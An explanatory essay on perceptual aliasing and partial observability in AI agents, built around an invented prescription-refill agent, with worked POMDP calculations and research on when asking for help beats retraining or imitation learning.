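# When an agent should ask for help rather than retrain on ambiguous situations

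## An agent that cannot tell two situations apart

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. That information is rarely complete, so two situations can look identical to the agent yet require different actions. Researchers call this perceptual aliasing. When it leads to mistakes, developers often respond with more training. They can also build the agent to stop and ask a person, which takes time. The choice requires care because a mistake caused by too little training can look the same from outside as one caused by a missing fact.

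### The refill agent

Suppose a software agent handles prescription renewals. It reads each patient's pharmacy record and either approves the refill or holds it, in which case the patient goes without. One of the drugs is a common blood-pressure tablet that the kidneys clear from the body. Of the patients who request it, 90% are stable, meaning their health hasn't changed since a doctor prescribed it, and the agent should approve their refills. The other 10% are at risk because they have since developed kidney disease and their old dose could now harm them, so the agent should hold their refills. The pharmacy record contains drugs, doses and dates, and it is identical for both groups.

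Wrongly holding a stable patient's refill carries a penalty of 10, in arbitrary units, and wrongly approving an at-risk patient's refill carries a penalty of 200. A correct decision carries no penalty. The agent currently holds all of these requests, for an average penalty of 9 per request (90% of 10). Approving them all would raise the average to 20 (10% of 200). But holding them all means that nine in ten patients don't get a medicine they should have.

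This example is invented, and later sections reuse its numbers, along with three more. Leaving a request undecided carries a penalty of 4 for either kind of patient, and asking a pharmacist carries a penalty of 2. The pharmacist can call the clinic but still errs 5% of the time on either kind of patient.

| Action | Cost for a stable patient (90%) | Cost for an at-risk patient (10%) |
|---|---|---|
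| Approve | 0 | 200 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 |
| Leave undecided | 4 | 4 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 2, plus 10 if the pharmacist errs | 2, plus 200 if the pharmacist errs |

This set-up resembles Doctronic, a chatbot that people in Utah have been able to use to renew prescriptions since January 2026. According to the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), the chatbot asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and either renews it or transfers the patient to a doctor.

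The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot, lists information such a database can lack, including recent laboratory values, new chronic kidney disease and a recent pregnancy. A prescription may also still be listed as active in the dispensing data after a doctor stopped the drug at the last visit.

The same memorandum gives some reasons for less alarm. People also renew prescriptions on limited records. In most US states a pharmacist can issue certain refills from the dispensing history alone, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. The pilot also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the invented example is probably harsher than the typical Utah case. However, the Office concedes that missing data matter most in long-term illness, which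 is what the pilot serves. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on the programme, points out that some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use.

### Observation, hidden state and policy

An observation is the information an agent receives about its situation at a given moment. For the refill agent, it is the pharmacy record. If an agent has memory, its observation is everything it has received so far, including answers to earlier questions.

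The hidden state consists of the facts that determine which action is right, whether or not the observation includes them. Here the only such fact is whether the patient has developed kidney disease.

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions, such as "hold every request that comes with this record". A policy may also assign probabilities to actions, as in "approve three in ten of these requests at random". In agents built on large language models, nobody writes the rule down. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines the policy as a function from the agent's whole history to a probability for each action, and identifies it with the model's internal parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *EnvRL* (2026), a paper on training such agents, writes the policy as π_θ(a | h), the probability of action a after history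 h when the trainable parameters are θ.

A policy update is any change to the policy through further training, including retraining and fine-tuning, while the observation stays unchanged. In the notation above, an update changes θ but not h.

By that definition, the refill agent must treat stable and at-risk patients with the same probabilities, whatever θ is, because both arrive with the same h. Training can change how often it holds or approves refills, but the rates will be the same for both groups. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) states the general point for agents with memory: a policy that treats two histories alike must make errors on at least one of them when the right choice clearly differs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2026) makes a similar point about two environments that the agent cannot distinguish, where no single policy is optimal in both.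 The shortfall that remains even under the best policy is the unavoidable loss. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), this loss comes from incomplete information, and a more accurate learned representation would not remove it.

### The same situation as a POMDP

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which came out of operations research. Much of artificial intelligence has since used the account that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra gave in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). Developers of language-model agents also use the model, and the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the training of such agents as a POMDP.

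A POMDP has these parts, with the refill agent's version of each:

- A set of states. There are two, "stable" and "at-risk".
- A set of actions. Approve and hold are the obvious ones, but asking a question also counts.
- A transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. Questions do nothing to a patient's kidneys, so the state stays put until the agent approves or holds, which ends the case.
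- A set of observations, with a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. The pharmacy record has probability 1 in both states.
- A reward for each action in each state. Rewards are costs with the sign reversed, so approving an at-risk patient's refill earns −200.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent always knows the state. In a POMDP it has only observations, so it works from a belief, which is the probability of each state given its observations so far. The refill agent's belief that a patient is at-risk starts at 0.10. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a properly computed belief sums up the agent's whole past, so going back over old observations would add nothing about the current state.

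Bayes' rule supplies the computation. When the state does not change, the rule comes down to

b′(s) = O(s, a, o) × b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The new belief in a state is the old belief multiplied by the probability of the new observation in that state, divided by the total probability of the observation. For the pharmacy record, the new belief that a patient is at-risk is 0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1), which is still 0.10. The record has the same probability whether or not the patient is at-risk, so reading it again or more carefully doesn't change the belief.

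Suppose the agent asks the patient whether a test since the last refill has shown a kidney problem. Suppose also that 70% of at-risk patients answer yes, and so do 10% of stable patients, who misremember or misunderstand. (These two percentages are only for this calculation and not part of the running example.) After a yes, the products are 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 for the at-risk state and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the stable state, so the belief that the patient is at-risk rises to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), about 44%. After a no, the products are 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the belief falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.81), about 3.6%.

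The second answer changes the decision. Approving has a lower expected loss than holding when the agent's belief that the patient is at-risk is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. At that threshold, 200 times the probability that the patient is at-risk equals 10 times the probability that they are not. At 3.6%, the expected loss is 7.1 for approving and 9.6 for holding. Because the patients' answers differ, the agent can now treat them differently. It should approve those who answer no and keep holding those who answer yes.

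An agent can sometimes separate such situations without asking anyone. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares, with a goal in the third and the other three identical in appearance. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability. Its moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise go the wrong way. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the look-alike squares shifts from a third each to 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second move east without seeing the goal, it puts 74% on the easternmost square. The squares still look the same, but the agent can use what it knows about its own movements to judge which one it is in, which is why memory belongs in the definition of an observation. The refill agent cannot do this because it has only one unchanging record.

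### What the agent or its developers can do

There are five options when a request comes in with the ambiguous record.

- Act on the best guess. The agent takes the action with the lowest expected cost under its belief, which for the moment means holding. This is different from acting on the most likely state. The patient is probably stable, and approval would be right for a stable patient, but a wrong approval costs twenty times as much as a wrong hold.
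- Update the policy. Developers train the agent further, perhaps on examples of past requests with the correct decision attached, and it goes on working from the same record.
- Gather more information. The agent puts a question to the patient, requests a blood test or retrieves a fuller medical record, and then decides for itself. This changes the observation.
- Abstain. The agent declines to decide, and nobody else decides in its place. The patient learns at once that no ruling is coming and can look for another route, which is why the example prices this below a wrong hold.
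- Ask. The agent defers, meaning that it hands the decision to a helper, who then makes it. The helper here is the pharmacist. The asking fee, what one request costs in the helper's time and in delay, is 2 whatever the answer turns out to be.

If the pharmacist only reports a laboratory result and the agent still makes the decision, the agent has gathered information rather than deferred. Training can also teach an agent to ask patients questions. This updates its policy, but any new ability to tell stable patients from at-risk ones comes from the answers.

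In the POMDP model, gathering information is an action like any other. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman illustrate this in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. The agent can open a door, or it can take a small penalty to listen, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With the penalties they chose, the best plan is to keep listening until one side has two more reports than the other, when the agent is about 97% sure where the tiger is. As they made the tiger less dangerous, the best plan changed to listening only once, and then to not listening at all. When they made the agent's hearing worse, the best plan was to listen more. How much effort an agent should put into finding out therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be and how reliable the information is.

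Most of the five options have a counterpart in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of the renewals the system accepts and denies, and of how many in each group a physician reviews. For certain blood thinners, the Office's memorandum proposes screening questions about bleeding, recent procedures and other drugs, and a yes to any of them sends the request to a physician. In practice, the AI usually does not finish a request alone. It completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic relays. But a physician can help only with the cases that reach one, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom the essay also quotes, object that "rules cannot escalate on data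 the system does not see."

People disagree about which option to prefer. ABC News reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the programme in a March letter. The Office considered a rule under which Doctronic could renew a prescription only with the patient's full medical record, or after the patient had agreed to a free video appointment. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many of them might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of those steps and note the reason when they decline. In its decision, the Office also weighed the harm a needless hold can do, citing an estimate that links some 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

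The refill agent is a numerical example of the same problem. Its record lacks the one fact needed to decide the case. Should the agent keep holding the request, look for more information, leave the request undecided, or ask the pharmacist to decide, at a penalty of 2? Or should its developers retrain it?

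## When ambiguity forces a loss and when it does not

Retraining the refill agent makes sense only if it can lower the agent's average penalty of 9 without changing the pharmacy record. Whether it can depends on what the look-alike situations have in common. Ambiguity doesn't always force a loss, and when it does, a short calculation gives the amount.

### Harmless and harmful aliasing

*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term perceptual aliasing in work on a simulated robot that stacks coloured blocks. The robot points two markers at objects and sees the world only as 20 bits, most of them about the marked objects. Two different piles give the same bits when the markers rest on similar parts of them, and a single pile can give different bits depending on where the markers are. The paper's definition covers both cases, but only the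 first matters here, where different hidden states produce the same observation.

They wrote that such aliasing can be "a blessing or a curse". It is a blessing when the observation leaves out details that make no difference to the task, because the agent then has fewer cases to learn. For example, the refill agent's record doesn't show whether an at-risk patient's kidney disease is moderate or severe, but the agent should hold the refill either way. Aliasing is harmful only when no single action is best in every state that produces the observation, as with stable and at-risk patients.

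Usage varies. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, applies "perceptual aliasing" only to places that look similar and require different actions, which is the harmful kind. Whitehead and Ballard had a separate label, "inconsistent", which does not quite mean harmful. In one of their examples, a row of seven states leads to a goal worth 5,000, and moving right is always best. The third and sixth states look the same to the agent. Each extra step before the goal cuts the reward by a fifth, so moving right is worth 2,048 from the third state and 4,000 from the sixth. They count the shared observation as inconsistent because these values differ, yet an agent that always moves right makes no mistake. (Such an observation can still upset an agent that is learning, which the next section takes up.)

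*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states the distinction as a theorem. Each possible world has a set of valid actions. A policy that always acts validly exists exactly when, for every observation, at least one action is valid in every world consistent with that observation. To prove this, suppose a policy always acts validly. Its action on each observation must then be valid in every world consistent with that observation. Conversely, if such an action exists for every observation, a policy can take it.

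Comparing worlds two at a time is not enough to apply this test. Suppose three worlds look alike, and the valid actions are A or B in the first, B or C in the second, and A or C in the third. Any two share a valid action, but no action is valid in all three.

If no action is valid in more than one of k look-alike worlds, the best success rate that a random policy can guarantee is 1/k. The policy's chances of success across the worlds add up to at most 1, and it gets 1/k in each by choosing with equal probability among k actions, one valid in each world. An agent that knows one world is more likely than the others can do better on average by always choosing an action that is valid in that world, but it then fails every time in the others.

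Heng tried this on a large language model with 40 tasks in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared parameter, and the model has to name the version now in force. When the last event is missing, the log fits three histories, each of which leaves a different version in force. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see that event. Without it, the model solved between 12 and 17, and no variant did significantly better than one in three, whether the model reasoned for longer, worked alongside reviewers or took a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40. The chance-level scores were expected, because the theorem rules out anything better when the log contains no clue. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the same model could solve every task without training once it had the missing fact.

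### How large the loss is

Heng's test gives only a yes-or-no answer. A developer also needs to know how much loss the ambiguity causes, and *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* gives the formulas for calculating it.

Write c(s, a) for the cost of action a in state s, and c\*(s) for the cost of the best action in that state. Write Q(a | h) for the expected cost of action a after observation h, which is the average of c(s, a) weighted by the agent's belief. The unavoidable loss after h is then

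D(h) = min over a of Q(a | h) − E[c\*(s)]

where E is the average under the same belief. The first term is the lowest expected cost that the agent can reach from its observation. The second is what it would pay if it always knew the state. For the refill agent, the first term is 9, from holding every refill, and the second is 0, so D is 9.

D is zero exactly when some action is best in every state that has a positive probability, so an agent can be very unsure which state it is in and lose nothing by it. In the paper's simulation, an object has a hidden orientation. The agent sees only the object's position on a plane and must choose between two programmes of action to bring it close to a goal. By design, half of the 38,400 combinations of history and goal in each test set were ambiguous, because two mirror-image orientations fitted the observations equally well. The best actions for the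 two orientations conflicted in only 27% of the ambiguous cases in one test set and 30% in the other. Counting every ambiguous case as a problem would therefore have overestimated the number of harmful ones more than threefold. The same two orientations can require different actions for one goal and the same action for another, and these percentages are specific to this simulation and its 25 goals.

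When the best actions do conflict, there is a minimum loss. Suppose the states behind an observation include two groups, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and different best actions. In the first group, every other action costs at least Δ₁ more than the best one, and in the second group at least Δ₂ more. The agent's action cannot be the best one for both groups. If it is wrong for the first, the expected loss is at least p₁Δ₁, and if it is wrong for the second, at least p₂Δ₂. So

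D(h) ≥ min{p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂}

For the refill agent, p₁Δ₁ is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for stable patients and p₂Δ₂ is 0.1 × 200 = 20 for at-risk patients. The bound is 9, and holding every refill reaches it.

If there are only two actions, an exact formula covers any number of states. Let δ(s) be the cost of one action in state s minus the cost of the other. Then

D(h) = ½ (E|δ| − |E δ|)

Let δ be the figure for approving minus the figure for holding. It is 0 − 10 = −10 for a stable patient and 200 − 0 = 200 for an at-risk patient. The average of |δ| is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29, and the average of δ is −9 + 20 = 11. The loss is half the difference, (29 − 11)/2 = 9, as before.

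The formula works because 29 is the sum of the two expected penalties, 20 for approving and 9 for holding, and 11 is the difference between them. Subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result gives the smaller penalty, 9. If one action were at least as good as the other in every state, δ would never change sign, both averages would have the same size, and the loss would be zero.

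An agent that approves every refill incurs a penalty of 20, of which 9 is unavoidable and 11 comes from choosing the wrong action. Further training could remove the 11. But the refill agent already holds every request, so it already has the minimum penalty of 9, and no policy update can lower that as long as the agent can only approve or hold.

The size of the loss also depends on how close the agent is to indifference. If the probability that a patient is at-risk is p, the loss is the smaller of 10(1 − p) and 200p. This peaks at the threshold found earlier, p = 1/21, where both actions have an expected loss of about 9.5. Knowing the patient's state would therefore prevent the most loss when the two actions are tied, even though a tie can make the decision seem unimportant. The refill agent, at 10%, is not far from this point.

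Across a whole caseload, the unavoidable loss is the average of D over all the observations the agent receives. In the earlier calculation, the agent asks patients about a kidney test. The unavoidable loss is about 5.6 for each of the 16% who answer yes and about 7.1 for each of the 84% who answer no. Asking therefore lowers the average from 9 to 6.9, not counting the trouble of asking.

Extra actions can also lower the floor. Leaving every request undecided gives a loss of 4, so the floor is at most 4 when that option is available. Because leaving a request undecided is only 4 worse than the best action for either kind of patient, Δ₁ and Δ₂ both shrink to 4, and the min{p₁Δ₁, p₂Δ₂} bound becomes min{3.6, 0.4} = 0.4. If the options are approving, holding and leaving undecided, the true loss is 4, ten times the bound. When a cautious middle option exists, the bound still proves that some loss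 is unavoidable, but it can greatly underestimate the amount.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* reverses the argument, treating good enough performance as evidence that an agent can tell the important situations apart. If an agent bets on the basis of its memory and its average loss over pairs of histories is below a certain threshold, its memory cannot be merging histories that call for opposite, confident bets. The threshold depends on how often such pairs come up and how lopsided the odds are.

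### Two states, one observation and many steps

The refill agent makes one decision per patient, and then the case ends. When an agent acts repeatedly in the same surroundings, its losses can accumulate. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a small problem to show how severe these losses can be and to prove four facts about such agents.

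An agent receives the same observation in two states and has two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while B incurs a penalty of R and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped, so B moves the agent back to the first state. The agent must not see its rewards as they arrive, because a penalty would reveal which state it is in. The blog post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* raises this point and suggests imagining that the rewards come later.

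Rewards further in the future count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so earning R at every step forever is worth R/(1 − γ) in total. The table gives the totals for four ways of acting, with an example in the last column.

| Way of acting | Total reward | If R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the state and always picks the action that works | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
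| Repeats one action, with a lucky start | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |
| Picks A or B at random, half the time each | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, with an unlucky start | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |

An agent that repeats one action succeeds at most once. Success moves it to the state where that action fails, and it stays there, losing R at every step.

**Fact 1. Confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount.** The gap in return between an agent that knows the state and one that repeats a single action is 2γR/(1 − γ), or 18 in the example, and it grows without limit as R grows. Singh and colleagues took this as a warning against expecting performance to degrade gracefully when standard learning algorithms are run on incomplete observations.

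**Fact 2: a random policy can beat every deterministic one by an arbitrarily large amount.** The policies compared here are memoryless, meaning they choose from the current observation alone and use the same probabilities at every step. Picking A or B with equal probability earns 0 on average. When γ is above 0.5, that beats repeating one action by R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), or 8 in the example. This margin assumes a start that favors the repeated action. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the repeated action averages −9, and the random policy wins for any γ above zero.

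**Fact 3: the best random policy can still fall arbitrarily far short of full knowledge.** When both starting states are equally likely, no fixed mix of A and B does better than choosing each half the time. That policy earns 0, while an agent that knows the state earns R/(1 − γ). Randomising therefore recovers about half of the reward lost to ambiguity and leaves a gap of 10.

**Fact 4: the best policy may have to change from one step to the next.** An agent that alternates between A and B makes at most one mistake. Whether its first action moves it to the other state or fails and leaves it where it is, the other action will work next, and alternating keeps working from then on. Even if the first action fails, the agent earns 8 out of a maximum of 10. But it has to remember its last action or count the steps, and Singh and colleagues were looking for policies that need no memory.

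The unavoidable loss in this problem therefore depends on what the observation includes. An agent that observes only its current view loses 10, while one that also remembers its last action loses at most 2.

### Why randomising helps there but not with refills

If the refill agent approved a random fraction q of its requests, its expected penalty would be 20q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 11q. This is lowest at q = 0, so approving any requests increases the expected penalty. For any single decision, choosing at random can't do better than the best action, because the expected penalty of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' expected penalties and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

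In the two-state problem, the agent's policy also influences which state it will be in. Suppose it picks A with probability p. When p is high, the agent soon leaves the state where A works and then lingers in the one where A fails. Over a long run it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time where A works, earning (2p − 1)R per step on average, and a fraction p where A fails, losing the same amount per step. Together these come to

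average reward per step = −(2p − 1)²R

The average reward per step follows a curve that peaks at 0 when p = ½. At p = 0.9 the agent spends 90% of its time in the state where its preferred action fails, and it loses 0.64R per step. Always taking the same action, whichever it is, loses R per step. Singh and colleagues attribute the curve to the fact that changing the policy alters both the value of each state and how often the agent is in it. They compare the problem to two-player games, where random strategies can be best because each player's choice is hidden from the other.

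Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, give a general version. The total reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If only the agent's response to one observation varies, the degree of those polynomials is at most the number of states that could produce that observation. Two states allow a squared term, like the one above. With only one state, the degree is at most one, so mixing two actions always gives a total reward between those of the two actions, and the agent has no reason to randomise. A higher degree makes a gain from randomising possible but doesn't guarantee one. Finding the best memoryless random policy is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

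A developer should check whether the agent's actions affect the hidden states it will meet later. The refill agent's actions do not, because approving one request does not affect the next patient's kidneys. If at-risk patients came back each month in worse health after a wrong approval, the straight line would no longer describe the agent's losses, and its best policy could be different.

### Observations that are nearly the same

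Outside invented examples, two observations are rarely exactly the same. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robots to assemble boxes, fold laundry and join magnetic blocks. Camera images from two moments in such a task can look very similar but require different movements. The paper calls this soft aliasing and derives a lower bound on the errors it causes.

The bound uses three quantities:

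- ε is the distance between the two observations in the form in which the policy receives them.
- Δₐ is the distance between the two target distributions of actions, one for each situation. Yu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- L is a limit on how sharply the policy responds to its input. If two inputs are ε apart, the policy's action distributions are at most Lε apart. Mathematicians call such a policy L-Lipschitz.

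The policy's error in each situation is the distance between its own action distribution and the target. The larger of the two errors must be at least

½ (Δₐ − Lε)

or zero, if that is negative. To see why, imagine travelling from one target to the other by way of the policy's own two outputs. The trip consists of the error in the first situation, a middle stretch of at most Lε, and the error in the second. It can't be shorter than the direct distance Δₐ, so the two errors add up to at least Δₐ − Lε, and the larger one is at least half of that. If the targets are 10 apart, the observations 0.5 apart and L is 4, the policy's outputs differ by at most 2. Its errors then add up to at least 8, and one of them is at least 4.

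When ε is zero, the observations are fully aliased and the bound is half of Δₐ for any L. When ε is above zero, the result assumes that the policy is smooth, at least for inputs near these two. A policy with L = 20 could match both targets in the example, so this loss, unlike the refill agent's loss of 9, is not strictly unavoidable. Training might produce a policy that responds to the difference between the observations, but a policy this steep may also overreact to small, irrelevant changes, such as a flicker in the lighting.

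The bound also measures the distance between actions without accounting for how well they work. A robot might pick up a sleeve equally well from the left or the right, even though the two movements are far apart. If the training data favoured the left in one situation and the right in the other, the bound would be positive even though one movement would work in both.

Yu and colleagues also give a version that accounts for how often each situation occurs. If one makes up a share α of cases and the other 1 − α, the average squared error is at least α(1 − α)(Δₐ − Lε)². In the example, this lower bound is 16 for an even split and 5.76 for a 90/10 split. A rare situation adds little to the average error, even when mistakes in it are serious, as with the refill agent's at-risk patients.

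Anything that moves the two observations further apart weakens the bound. Yu and colleagues gave their robots a form of memory, a record of their recent estimates of their own progress, and the average success rate on the three tasks was 29.4 percentage points higher than without it. The gain is consistent with the bound but doesn't test it directly, because better information about progress could also help a robot in other ways.

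A pharmacy record could be nearly ambiguous in the same sense. Suppose that at-risk patients' records usually listed a new drug that doctors prescribe for kidney disease, one entry among dozens. An agent that overlooked the entry would treat both groups alike and incur the same loss of 9 as before, but a policy update could teach it to notice. Heng makes the same distinction for teams of agents: if their combined observations contain the deciding fact and the team still fails, the problem is how they share information. The refill agent's record has no such entry, so its minimum loss stays at 9.

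## How retraining on ambiguous cases can make behaviour worse

The previous section showed that no policy update, whatever the training method, can bring the refill agent's average penalty below 9 as long as the agent can only approve or hold. Some updates push the penalty well above 9. Whether that happens depends on what the developers train the agent on, and a careful update might leave the agent no better or worse than before.

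### Copying the commonest correction

Suppose the developers notice that nine in ten patients are wrongly going without their tablets. They take 1,000 past requests with the ambiguous record and ask doctors to look up each patient's kidney function and write down the correct decision. The doctors write "approve" 900 times and "hold" 100 times, and all the labels are correct. The developers then fine-tune the agent to reproduce them.

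Fine-tuning of this kind usually minimises the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the labels are under the policy. For a policy that approves with probability q, the average cross-entropy is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.9, so the agent learns the frequencies of the labels. An agent that approves 1% of requests has a cross-entropy of 4.1 and an average penalty of 9.1. When it approves 90%, the cross-entropy falls to 0.33, but the average penalty rises to 18.9.

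In another 1,000 requests, the agent approves about 810 of the 900 stable patients and 90 of the 100 at-risk patients. The 90 wrong approvals add 200 each to the penalty, or 18,000, and the 90 wrong holds add 10 each, or 900. The total is 18,900, which confirms the average of 18.9 per request. Many systems take the most probable action instead of sampling. An agent that does this approves everyone, and its average penalty is 20 per request.

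| Policy | Requests approved | Decisions that match the correct label | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything (before the update) | 0% | 10% | 9 |
| Sample from the learned frequencies | 90% | 82% | 18.9 |
| Take the likeliest action | 100% | 90% | 20 |

Accuracy improves from 10% to 82% or 90% while the penalty more than doubles. Accuracy weights a wrong hold and a wrong approval equally, although the penalty for one is twenty times the penalty for the other, so a team that judged the update by accuracy alone would release it.

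Copying the most common label gives the wrong policy only when between 1 in 21 and half of patients are at-risk. In that range, "approve" is still the most common label, but approving is no longer the better choice. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the range would disappear.

Who writes the labels also matters. A pharmacist who saw only the pharmacy record and weighed the penalties would mark all 1,000 requests "hold", and an agent that copied those labels would stay at 9. Retraining on the doctors' labels makes the agent worse because those labels depend on kidney results that the agent will never see.

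### Copying a teacher who sees more

Developers often train an agent on a better-informed teacher deliberately. A teacher with a complete map of a building, for instance, can give a learning robot the right instruction at every step. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied what the student learns from this. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap, and they proved that a student who fits the teacher as well as possible ends up with an average:

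π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

The student's probability of taking action a after observation o is the teacher's probability of taking it, averaged over the hidden states that could have produced o. For the refill agent, the average is 90% "approve" and 10% "hold", which is the sampling policy in the table.

A student that averages a teacher's good actions across situations it can't tell apart can learn a bad plan. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it but opens only with a code, which the agent could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two carry a penalty of 2 each, and their positions change every time. An agent that doesn't know the positions should enter the code and collect 1. The teacher knows them and always picks the door with the 2, so the student learns to pick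 one of those three doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. Later training on rewards may not fix this, because the student would have to unlearn the habit and then find a long code by chance. They conclude that starting with imitation is strictly worse here than starting without it.

In Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, a smaller counterexample separates the loss that ambiguity forces from the loss that copying adds. It has two hidden states, two observations and a single decision. With convenient numbers filled in, it goes like this:

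- A third of cases are in state 1, which always produces the first observation.
- Two-thirds are in state 2. Half of these also produce the first observation, and the other half produce the second.
- Action A earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2.
- Action B earns 0.1 in state 2 and nothing in state 1.

After the first observation, the two states are equally likely. An agent that knew the state would earn 0.55 on average, half of 1 plus half of 0.1. An agent that doesn't know it should always take A and earn 0.5, so the unavoidable loss is only 0.05. The teacher takes A in state 1 and B in state 2, so the student learns to take A half the time and B half the time. It earns 0.275, half of what the teacher earns.

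If action B earns ε in state 2 instead of 0.1, the best policy still earns 1/2 and the copied policy earns (1 + ε)/4. As ε approaches zero, the unavoidable loss vanishes, but copying still loses almost half of what the best policy earns. Imitation can therefore do harm even when the ambiguity is minor. More data would not help, since the student already matches the teacher as closely as its observation allows. Cai and colleagues proved that the shortfall persists with unlimited data, whatever policy collected the examples.

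They also identified two requirements that together make copying safe. The first observation must determine the first state, and the previous state, last action and new observation must together determine each later state. A student can then work out the state at each step and do what the teacher would do. The refill agent doesn't meet the first requirement because its record does not determine the patient's state.

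### Why the student never learns to look

The averaging formula also means that the student never takes an action the teacher never takes, because the average for that action is zero. A teacher who already knows the hidden fact has no reason to look for it, so the student doesn't learn to look for it either.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of the two-door tiger problem from the first section. The reward is 10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening. For simplicity, suppose listening always reveals the tiger's position. The teacher knows where the tiger is, so it never listens in its demonstrations. To the student, the teacher seems to pick doors at random, and copying that gives an average reward of −45, before any discount for delay. An agent that listens first gets 9.

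The paper also gives a more everyday example. People picking fruit squeeze it to judge whether it is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch could instead turn doubtful fruit around and inspect the other side, but people rarely need to, so the robot never sees it done.

The refill agent could lose a good habit in this way. Suppose it sometimes asked patients about a kidney test before deciding. Doctors with the laboratory results on their screens would not need to ask, so fine-tuning the agent on their decisions would push its probability of asking towards zero.

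### Remedies for the imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues' own remedy, ADVISOR, has the student imitate the teacher only where the student could in principle do so. During training, a second policy tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observation. The student imitates the teacher where this prediction succeeds and learns from rewards where it fails. Weihs and colleagues report that ADVISOR beat imitation alone, reward training alone and fixed combinations of the two on a range of simulated tasks.

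Ambiguity could still cause trouble when one possibility is much more likely than the other. For the refill agent, the second policy would predict "approve" with 90% confidence. That prediction would look accurate for stable patients and badly wrong for at-risk ones, so the agent would go on imitating approvals and use rewards mainly for the at-risk cases. Its final behaviour would depend on the relative strength of imitation and rewards. The paper also mentions measures that compare predictions across all the states that could produce an observation, and these would treat both groups of patients alike.

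Vuorio and colleagues' method infers from the demonstrations what the teacher was trying to achieve, instead of imitating the teacher's actions. The developers add an estimate of the penalty for exploring, since the demonstrations contain no information on that. The agent then practises in a simulator without being told the hidden fact, and can discover that listening is worthwhile. The method requires someone to supply the simulator and a sensible estimate of the penalty.

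A third approach is to change the teacher. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) trained a language model to do household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in a text game called ALFWorld. The teacher was a stronger model that was given every object's location and instructed to use this information without revealing it. When the student searched drawer after drawer for a phone that was on a desk, the teacher's feedback was that phones are often on desks and that desks are quicker to search. The student could use that advice in a house it had never seen.

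The next experiment tested how much the teacher should reveal. Five versions of the teacher, which differed only in their instructions, each corrected the same student for one round of training. Before that round, the student completed 65.7% of its test tasks.

| Teacher | Student's success after one update |
|---|---|
| Makes almost no use of the hidden information | 73.1% |
| Uses it but gives reasons the student could have found | 91% |
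| States the hidden information openly | 5.22% |

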